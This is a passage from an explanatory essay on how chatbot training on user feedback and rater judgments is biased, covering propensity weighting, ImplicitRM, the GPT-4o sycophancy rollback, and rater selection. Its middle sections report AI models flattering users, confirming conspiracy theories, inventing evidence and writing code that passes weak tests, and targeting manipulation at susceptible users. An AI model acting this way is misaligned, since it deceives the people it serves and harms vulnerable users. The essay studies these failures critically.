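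And weighting fails completely when nobody notices a flaw. If accepting users never objected, the log would contain no reports from them to multiply, and the estimate would be just the 300 flaws that critical users reported, a tenth of the true number.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied the method to recommender systems in *Recommendations as Treatments*, and they therefore assume that every propensity is above zero. They are fairly optimistic about the other problem, the need to estimate propensities. In their tests on film ratings, even inaccurate estimates beat ignoring the bias, as long as they were better than treating every rating as equally likely to appear.

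### What changes between recommendations and chat

The same ambiguity arises in recommender systems, where most people never click on most items. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) use the same equation as above in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*. A click happens only if the user has seen the item and finds it relevant, so a missing click may just mean that the user never saw the item.

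Saito and colleagues prove that giving every click the same extra weight doesn't remove the bias when some items are more visible than others. This also applies to Meta's rebalancing of hearts. They instead weight each click by the inverse of its propensity. Because very small propensities produce very large weights, they also cap the weights, which adds a little bias but makes the results much more stable.

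In recommendation, $T$ depends mostly on exposure, and a streaming service at least knows which films it put on its front page. A chatbot shows every answer to the user who asked for it, so the propensity depends on that user's attention and motives, which the company can't observe directly. Even for recommender systems, the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) called estimating propensities under selection bias an open problem.

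### ImplicitRM

ImplicitRM is the most direct attempt to bring these methods to chatbots. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and several universities, describe it in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They use it to train a reward model on signals such as copying, without counting silence as dislike.

For each prompt and answer, the method estimates $r$, the chance that the user liked the answer, and $t$, the chance that the user gives feedback. It then divides the data into four groups. The last column shows how the method would treat an answer that got no feedback, with $r$ = 60% and $t$ = 20%.

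| Group | Liked the answer | Inclined to act | In the log | Probability, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-active | Yes | Yes | Copy | 0% |
| Negative-active | No | Yes | Silence | 9% |
| Positive-passive | Yes | No | Silence | 55% |
| Negative-passive | No | No | Silence | 36% |

The 55%, for instance, is the chance that the user liked the answer and didn't act, divided by the total chance of silence:

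$$\frac{r(1-t)}{1-rt} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.12} \approx 0.55$$

ImplicitRM therefore trains the reward model as if this silent answer were 55% liked and 45% disliked. If $t$ were 90%, as it might be for a type of answer that satisfied users nearly always copy, the same silence would count as only 13% liked. Writing $w$ for this share (which is 1 for any answer the user copied), the reward model's penalty is

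$$-\left[\,w\log r + (1-w)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

A matching penalty trains the propensity estimate. The system alternates between estimating the groups and updating both estimates.

Wang and colleagues prove that this objective is unbiased, meaning on average it equals the one a developer would use if every user's opinion were known. In the example, users copy 12% of such answers, which count as fully liked. The other 88% get no feedback and count as 55% liked. The average is 60%, which is correct if $r$ is 60%.

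The theorem depends on a demanding condition, though, which is that the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose the system swapped the two numbers, setting $r$ to 20% and $t$ to 60%. It would still predict copies 12% of the time, so it would fit the log equally well. Silent answers would now count as 9% liked, and the average would come to 20%, matching the assumed $r$ just as it does with the correct numbers. The formulas treat liking and acting symmetrically, so the system needs something else to tell them apart, such as the starting values or the design of the network. The theorem shows that the method works once the developer has the right probabilities, but not that a log of copies is enough to find them.

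### How well it works, and on what data

Wang and colleagues compared ImplicitRM with fifteen other methods on three public data sets. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The naive method counts silence as dislike.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
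| Best rival on each data set | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM's gain is large over the naive method but modest over the best rival. Plain inverse propensity weighting did badly, probably because the researchers had to adapt it by counting silent answers as disliked, which it isn't designed for. Language models trained with ImplicitRM's reward models also became safer. For one of them, the score on HarmBench, a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, was 0.84 with the naive reward model, 0.91 with the best rival and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

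The researchers simulated silence in these experiments instead of observing whether real users copied answers. The data sets contain a rating for every answer (GPT-4 supplied them in UltraFeedback), and the researchers hid some of the good ratings. This let them check the predictions against the full ratings, which would be impossible with a real log, but it also means they chose the process that produced the silence.

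That process may have been too easy a test of ImplicitRM. Under the researchers' formula, the chance of acting is 1 for a liked answer and 0.5 for a disliked one. If they applied it to yes-or-no labels, every liked answer would draw an action, and only random masking in a later step would hide any of them. All liked answers would then be equally likely to stay hidden, and the data would contain little of the uneven propensity that ImplicitRM is meant to handle. Results got much worse when the researchers froze the propensity estimate, and they concluded that propensities vary. But a poor fixed estimate could have the same effect.

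They also varied the share of liked answers that draw a reaction, but only from 10% to 90%. ImplicitRM's lead over the naive method was largest at 10%, which is encouraging, though hearts on Meta's chatbot are far rarer than that. By contrast, *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (2023), which addresses the same two problems of ambiguous silence and uneven propensity to react, includes live A/B tests.

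### What ImplicitRM leaves uncorrected

ImplicitRM uses pairs of prompts and answers, with no information about the user. If an accepting user and a critical user ask the same question and get the same answer, the method assigns them the same propensity.

In the first example, users object to 315 of 3,000 flaws, or 10.5%. Dividing each group's objections by 0.105 gives the right total of 3,000, but it attributes 1,714 flaws to the critical users, who received 300, and 1,286 to the accepting users, who received 2,700. Critical users still account for 57% of the corrections. This does little harm if everyone wants the same thing from an answer, but if critical users want brief technical answers and accepting users want patient explanations, the reward model will favour brevity for both.

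*Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, which applies ideas from causal inference to preference data, also lists confounding by user-specific factors as a persistent problem in the field. Recommender systems can address this more easily, because Saito and colleagues' unit of analysis is a user-item pair. ImplicitRM's objective would allow a chatbot company to add a summary of the user's past behaviour to the input, but the company would have to keep feedback linked to accounts.

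ImplicitRM also treats every copy as proof that the user liked the answer, classing it as positive-active with complete certainty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some copies may be misclicks, but hurried users who copy a wrong answer without reading it may be a more common problem.

### Asking a random sample

Researchers can ask some of the silent people what they think instead of guessing. Marlin and colleagues did this with Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio in 2006. Listeners who followed a link to the study rated ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000. The researchers also had ratings that 5,400 of these listeners had given to songs on the list in ordinary use. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs.

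From the random ratings of 400 participants, the researchers estimated how likely each opinion was to appear in the ordinary data. A five-star opinion had a 22.5% chance of appearing, and a one-star opinion had a 1.4% chance. Part of the gap arises because listeners could steer their station towards songs they liked, so they rarely heard ones they hated. A model that used these estimates predicted the other participants' random ratings with an average error of 0.71 stars, compared with 1.21 for a model that did not use them.

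When the model learned the propensities itself, with the same estimates only as a starting point, it improved much less. It tended to attribute almost all the missing ratings to two-star opinions. This suggests that ImplicitRM, which has no random sample to learn from, may have a similar problem.

Schnabel and colleagues later used 5% of the random ratings from the same study to estimate propensities, which cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. They also asked 290 online workers to rate coats, some that the workers had chosen to look at and some selected at random. This time they estimated propensities from characteristics of the workers and coats, without any random ratings, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The data sets are too different for a clean comparison, but the results are consistent with a small random sample being very valuable.

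A chatbot company could use the same calculation:

$$P(\text{reacts} \mid \text{opinion}) = \frac{P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{reacts}) \times P(\text{reacts})}{P(\text{opinion})}$$

Suppose users rate 0.6% of answers unprompted, and half of those ratings are thumbs-down. The company then asks users about a random sample of answers and finds that they are dissatisfied with 20% of them. The probability that a user rates an answer unprompted is therefore 0.5 × 0.006 / 0.2 = 1.5% when dissatisfied and 0.5 × 0.006 / 0.8 = 0.375% when satisfied. Each thumbs-down represents about 67 unsatisfactory answers, and each thumbs-up represents about 267 satisfactory ones. The company can apply these weights to its whole log, or calculate separate ones for new and experienced users.

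Asking users for feedback works only if they reply. The songs in the LaunchCast study were chosen at random, but the participants were volunteers. If a tenth of chatbot users answer a pop-up question, they may be mostly the same people who already press the feedback buttons. The company would at least know whom it had asked and could see which groups didn't reply, which it can't do when feedback arrives unprompted.

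Asking users also can't reveal flaws they missed. Suppose accepting users notice 20% of flaws and mention a quarter of those, which gives the 5% in the first example, while critical users notice 75% and mention 80% of those. If the company asked about every answer and everyone replied honestly, it would learn of 540 flaws from accepting users and 225 from critical users, or 765 in total. Apparent satisfaction would fall from 97% to 92%, but only 70% of answers are sound.

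To find the rest, someone who can recognise the flaws has to check randomly chosen answers, whether or not anyone complained. A careful check of 500 would put the flaw rate at 30%, give or take about 4 percentage points. It would be less useful for calculating weights, because the sample would include about 135 flawed answers to accepting users, and only about seven of those would have drawn an objection. The company could then estimate these users' propensity to object only as somewhere between 2% and 10%.

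## What models learn from approval

When users approve an answer without checking it, they are mostly approving of how it sounds. A company that trains on their approval will get more answers that sound good, whether or not they are right. One likely result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. OpenAI has explained how this happened with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

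### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. According to OpenAI, the April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among others. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

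The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI tested several candidates on users and that the winner was a version staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

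OpenAI also asks experienced staff to chat with each model before release, and some of them felt that this one was slightly off. The company says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, but the employees who spoke to the newspaper remember a clearer warning. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good quantitative results, and it chose to rely on the results.

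The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update, although the A/B testers had liked it. The vocal users were right. Flattery is probably easier to spot when it's aimed at somebody else, which may be one reason the two groups disagreed. A person in the A/B test saw ChatGPT praise their own ideas. After the release, people could also see it praise other people's, including a deliberately silly plan for a "soggy cereal cafe", which ChatGPT said had potential.

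OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously and add an optional "alpha" phase for users to give feedback before a release. These volunteers might well have caught this problem, but they would be even less typical of ChatGPT's users than the people who rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

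### How much of the blame belongs to the thumbs

OpenAI cautiously concluded that the changes, each of which had looked helpful by itself, together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

A made-up example shows how separate tests could miss this. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new rewards scores the flattering answer 0.7 higher. If OpenAI adds one new reward with 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still wins:

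$$0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.18$$

If it adds both, at 20% each, the flattering answer wins:

$$0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.7 = -0.04$$

(OpenAI hasn't said that the other changes in April were rewards. But a change to the data or to memory could tip the balance in much the same way, and the company has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases.)

The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that someone who goes by Pliny had posted a comparison of ChatGPT's prompts before and after the rollback. The earlier prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

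Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause, reporting that teams at OpenAI examined HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. But they also report that the March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March model flatter people.

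It isn't clear how new the reward was. OpenAI's second statement describes it as an addition in April, but its first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models. My best reading of the two, as far as an outsider can tell, is that the thumbs reward made an existing problem worse. A clean test would be to train the same model with and without this reward and change nothing else. Meta's experiment with hearts, in which helpfulness scores fell as hearts rose, came much closer to that.

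Removing the thumbs reward might not have stopped the release, because HH also did better on how often people came back. Rewarding return visits is worrying. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, but a company that treats frequent visits as success will still count the heaviest users among its most satisfied.

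The incentive remained after April. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new model wasn't connecting with users and pointed them to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence of thumbs data, which is that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is a good argument for having staff read the conversations users marked down. It's a weaker one for using the ratings as a reward, since a model can also get fewer thumbs-downs by agreeing with everyone or, like model D in the earlier example, by making mistakes few people notice.

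### Conversations that users like and may regret

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by Anthropic researchers and their colleagues, looks at which conversations users approve of. The researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has it if it could lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. For example, if a user describes a quarrel and Claude calls their partner "toxic" after hearing one side, that counts as potential for a distorted value judgment.

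An AI classifier rated each conversation from none to severe. Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the work.

Users in these conversations rarely objected. When a conversation involved a value judgment, nearly all users asked for a verdict ("am I wrong?"), and they usually accepted the one they got. A developer who read silence as approval would count most of these chats as successes.

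The researchers ran their classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential were more likely to get a thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subjects.

The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, and here the kinds came apart:

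- Where users had acted against their values or taken on Claude's value judgments, approval was well below average. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted, to an ex-partner for instance, and came back saying things like "it wasn't me".
- Where users had adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average. Many seemed to have acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, at some cost to their money or relationships, and most went on believing them.

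Some of the drop in the first group comes from the method. The classifier often recognised these cases because the user expressed regret, and people who have just done so are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The second group is more troubling because these users had already seen some of the consequences and still liked the conversation, so the problem didn't show up in their ratings.

Disempowering chats could get a higher share of positive ratings just because a different mix of users rates them, so the ratings don't quite show that people prefer disempowering answers. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with ordinary chats and 70% with disempowering ones. In ordinary chats, 1% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, so 54% of the ratings are positive. In disempowering chats, which are more emotional, 2% of both groups leave one, so 70% of the ratings are positive. Users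 also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

The explanation makes little difference to a company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though, because its reward model would learn from ratings that favour the disempowering chats.

The balance of the ratings may also get worse as models improve. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that Claude made fewer basic mistakes, so users had fewer to report and emotional conversations made up more of the remaining ratings. If so, a data set of thumbs ratings can shift towards these conversations without any change in how people behave.

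### Do other rewards hold flattery in check?

Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's claim that its main reward had limited sycophancy, but *Who's in Charge?* includes a relevant test of a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot to give a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 that worked best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus marked which were disempowering. Finally, the reward model selected the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets of these answers. As the sets grew, it would select disempowering answers more often if it tended to score them above the others, and less often if it tended to score them below.

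The reward model picked disempowering answers about as often as they came up. So it didn't share the bias in the raw thumbs data, which gives some support to OpenAI's view that other rewards can help. But it didn't favor the alternatives either, so if a company combined it with a thumbs reward, even a small weight on the thumbs reward might be enough to favor disempowering answers on prompts like these.

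The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so they don't show how the reward model would behave on ordinary prompts. Opus also sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference between them, and this noise could hide a modest preference in either direction.

### Why people approve

Ratings from real products can't separate what people like from who chooses to rate. Experiments can, because every participant gives a rating.

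*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives. Half got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and half got one that disapproved.

People who got the endorsement were 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality, and those who got them from a chatbot said they were 13% more likely to return to it. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so many of them evidently didn't realise that it was just taking their side.

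These participants hadn't chosen to press a feedback button, and they still preferred the flattering answers. The researchers also checked whether traits such as personality or attitudes to AI changed the effect on ratings, and found none that clearly did. If silent users have the same preference, a company could hear from more of them, even enough to make its ratings perfectly representative, and still train a sycophantic model.

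Another experiment varied agreement and tone separately. Participants read an answer that either took their side or didn't, in either a warm, human style or a neutral, machine-like one. Agreement affected how highly they rated the answer, but warmth made no clear difference. So a company probably can't solve the problem by making its honest answers friendlier.

The experiments compared only approval and disapproval. The researchers had tried neutral answers, but people often took them as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer support to criticism, but not how they would rate a tactful, noncommittal answer.

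*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement and changed its position only when the user gave it a good reason. Two sycophantic versions, soft and hard, were told to validate the user to different degrees, and the default version had no special instructions.

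The researchers tested the four versions on factual questions. In one test the model only had to answer, and in another a simulated user then argued repeatedly for a different answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one version and rated it on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher each version scored than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

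| Version | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

(The two accuracy tests use different questions, so only the comparison within each column means anything.)

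A company that chose between these models by user satisfaction would reject the most reliable one. It also couldn't distinguish the default version from the hard-sycophantic one, which gave up nearly every correct answer under pressure. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences, but the ratings reflected surprisingly little of this large gap in reliability. Encouragingly, extra flattery didn't earn higher ratings, so training on ratings might not make a model as sycophantic as the hard-sycophantic version. But nothing in these ratings would make a model less sycophantic either.

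The participants discussed topics with no right answers, and only the models were given the factual questions, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer. Participants may also have found the objective version blunt, and Naveed and Fain can't separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement. Cheng and colleagues' result suggests that disagreement was the bigger factor. Another hint is that participants' confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% of those with the default, and people may not enjoy becoming less sure of themselves, even when they should be.

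### Training a model to convince people

These experiments show what people reward, but not what a model learns from the reward. The best-known attempt to test that directly is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results under time pressure.

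For the stories, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and a reward model scored the argument. For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had typically written only two or three simple tests. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

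Training raised the share of outputs that these people judged correct by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share that were correct. In one version of the story task, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people's acceptance of the wrong answers rose from 41% to 65%. In programming, acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points. The trained models invented evidence from the stories and wrote programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

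The story result now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and published their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward model never saw the story during training, so it could only reward answers for being convincing, not for being correct. The model being trained saw a version of the story cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. In their rerun, this model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and making up reasons for it.

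The critics repeated one of the two versions of the story task with a newer model, gave it room to reason, and showed both models the full story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned a higher reward for being less accurate. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task. They found that about 30% of the programming problem descriptions had been cut short, but in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the better evidence, though it relies on ten student judges.

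Wen and colleagues replied that they left out the story deliberately, because real people can't check a long document for every answer and a reward model without the document imitates them. This is a fair description of many users. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule is like a judge who hasn't read the story, and can only reward an answer for sounding right. But the reply isn't a very convincing defence of an experiment about paid raters, because a company can give its raters the document and enough time to read it.

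The critics accept this distinction. They doubt that we can learn much from the experiment about training on raters' judgments, but they think optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. The two results also fit together quite well, since the model learned to be right when the reward could depend on the truth and to be persuasive when it couldn't.

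In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, a small minority of whom were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to target that minority.

A few users can have this effect, even though everyone else's feedback outweighs theirs, if the model can tell from the conversation who they are. Suppose a manipulative answer gains 0.5 points of reward from the 2% of users who are susceptible to it and loses 0.5 from the other 98%. A model that gave this answer to everyone would lose 0.48 points on average, but a model that gave it only to the susceptible users would gain 0.01. Training will slightly favour the second model's behaviour. The change would hardly show up in an A/B test, and testers who weren't susceptible would see a well-behaved chatbot.

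The users in this study were simulated, so it shows that training can produce such targeting, but not that this has happened to any released chatbot. The GPT-4o update flattered people indiscriminately, which is why so many noticed. A model that flattered only people who welcomed it would draw far fewer complaints. Even a tiny minority of users can be a lot of people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people by Hill and Valentino-DeVries's calculation.

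### Rating an answer after its consequences

If users approve of bad answers because they don't yet know how those answers will turn out, a company could ask for their feedback later. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

A company can use return visits as a long-term measure, but they can reward flattery. Users came back to HH more often, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them. Whether the advice worked would be a better measure.

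*RLHS* (2025) describes hindsight simulation, which bases ratings on simulated outcomes so that raters don't have to wait for real ones. Suppose someone asks a shopping chatbot for a waterproof camera, and it recommends one that isn't waterproof. If the customer rates the advice at once, they have to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can earn a good rating by making them too optimistic. In hindsight simulation, the customer first decides whether to buy the camera. Another model then simulates what happens next, including whether the camera meets the customer's needs, before the customer, or an AI standing in for them, gives a rating. Because the rating depends on the simulated outcome, the chatbot no longer gets a better rating by overselling the camera.

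This idea is promising for advice with a clear result. A simulator can look up whether a camera is waterproof, but it can't look up whether someone will be happier after leaving their partner. To find that out, a company would have to wait and ask the real person, which brings a new version of the silence problem. Suppose 1,000 people follow a chatbot's advice and it turns out badly for 300 of them. A month later, 60% of the other 700 still use the chatbot, but only 20% of the 300 do. A survey in the app would then reach 420 people with good outcomes and 60 with bad ones, so the failure rate would look like 12.5% instead of 30%. Contacting people who have left would help, if they reply.

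In the Claude ratings, approval was low where people had sent a message and regretted it, so asking for feedback later would probably expose much of that harm. People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still approved. Waiting longer might change some of their minds, but a company will need someone else's judgment to detect the harm to the rest.

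## The people hired or invited to judge answers

Paying people to judge answers mostly solves the problem of missing feedback, but the company then decides who the raters are and what they should value, and those decisions can bias the data too.

Some of the verdicts are also uninformative, because a rater with no opinion still has to pick an answer, whereas a user would just close the window. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) cites sixty years of research in which people answered questions without holding any real opinion, or made one up on the spot. Hiring raters therefore captures some preferences that users would not have reported, but it also adds noise that looks like preferences.

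### OpenAI's forty contractors

The best-documented raters are those who helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI.

Applicants first took a screening test. They flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by quality, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. For the flagging and ranking, the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own judgments, although this wasn't a strict cutoff. OpenAI said it couldn't choose a demographically varied team for legal reasons, so the question about cultural groups was partly a substitute.

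Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and about 90% had a university degree. (With so few respondents, each person accounts for about five percentage points.)

OpenAI also told the contractors that answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless, and shouldn't assume, for example, that "football" means the American game. Contractors had to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions correctly could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

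Each contractor had a lot of influence. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts, and usually only one contractor judged each comparison, so each contractor handled about 800 prompts on average. For each prompt, the contractor ranked four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine produces 36 pairs. One contractor's preference for long answers could therefore affect thousands of comparisons.

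Even here, some judgments were missing, since contractors skipped prompts where the task was very unclear and the researchers dropped ties. Users also influenced the data, because the prompts came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website. OpenAI had admitted most of these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, so the company's social circle affected which questions the model was trained on.

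Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they are aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and don't claim that their contractors represent humanity or even OpenAI's customers.

### Screening for agreement

A test like OpenAI's can screen out people who disagree with the researchers before data collection begins. Suppose 70% of applicants share the researchers' taste and agree with them on 85% of comparisons. The other 30% prefer a different style of answer and agree on 65%. To pass, applicants must match the researchers on at least 15 of 20 comparisons. About 93% of the first group will pass, but only about 25% of the second, so the second group will make up 30% of applicants but only about 10% of those hired.

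The finished data set holds no trace of the applicants who were rejected as raters, whereas users who never push back at least leave their conversations behind. The remaining raters will also tend to agree with each other, which can make a matter of taste look like a question with a right answer.

It isn't clear that this happened at OpenAI. The screened contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while a second group, hired from the same vendors without a test, agreed 77% of the time. So screening didn't produce an unusually uniform team, though it may still have brought the team's judgments closer to the researchers'. The 75% standard was also quite demanding. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so some of them might have failed a similar test marked by a colleague.

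Companies need to screen raters because some are careless, but removing unreliable raters can also change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out raters with highly inconsistent answers from two preference data sets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A routine quality check can therefore change what a model learns to treat as harmful, though this finding doesn't show which verdicts were right.

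Anthropic screened less in its early work. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of companies' published documents, reports that in 2022 Anthropic recruited mainly American online workers, chose the most prolific, and didn't filter them by agreement. The lack of a filter leaves more room for dissent, but favouring prolific workers gives the most influence to the people who contribute most, as also happens with user feedback.

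Whether screening for agreement is a mistake depends on what the raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- Extension: raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time for.
- Evidence: raters help the designers to find something out, such as whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive.
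- Authority: raters have a right to decide because they represent the public.

Screening raters for agreement with the designers makes sense when the raters are meant to extend the designers' own judgment. It defeats the purpose when they are meant to represent the public, because it removes the people who would have told the designers something unwelcome. Coyne also worries about companies picking raters who agree with them and then presenting the model's behaviour as the public's choice, which would let them blame the raters for bad behaviour. That charge would be unfair to Ouyang and colleagues, who say openly whose preferences they used.

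### Less disclosure, and more specialists

Outsiders know much less about who rates today's models. Chalkidis looked for answers to ten questions in the published documents of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Only the early GPT, Claude and Llama documents contained detailed answers, and later versions contained far less information or none.

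Chalkidis found no new information about how OpenAI hires or selects raters for GPT-4 and its successors up to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic says in its Claude 4 document of May 2025 that it works with data platforms that recruit and manage workers, but not who the workers are. Google says that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but not whether these include preference data. The GPT-5 and Claude 4 documents don't explain whether or how OpenAI and Anthropic use human preference data.

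The survey ends there, so it doesn't cover the 2026 system cards. Meta's 2026 paper on its character models is more open than most, since it at least includes the question raters answered.

Lambert and colleagues argued in 2023 that organisations using RLHF should have to explain whose preferences they include and how they weigh them. Published data sets don't provide this information. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that they typically contain only the prompt, the answers and the choice. A researcher can't use such data to check whether older raters chose differently or whether raters became less careful later in the day.

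Companies have said little about their move towards paid specialists. Sacra's *Free user votes replace paid raters*, a piece of investment research, says that the recruiting company Mercor matches AI labs with doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs for $50 to $100 an hour. This is thin evidence, and it doesn't show what share of preference data comes from specialists. But the price is plausible. At $75 an hour, a ten-minute judgment costs $12.50, near the top of the range Lambert gives for human preferences.

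Specialists can catch mistakes that ordinary users miss, such as a wrong dose in a fluent answer. With code, a computer can do some of the checking. Lambert describes a newer kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks where a program can check the result, for instance by running the model's code against tests. He says preference training is now largely about style and other things that are hard to quantify. Expert programmers are still useful for catching faults that the tests miss, such as a security hole or code that works but that nobody can maintain.

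### Who votes in Chatbot Arena

Other raters are volunteers, such as visitors to Chatbot Arena. On this public website, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into a ranking that companies and journalists follow closely.

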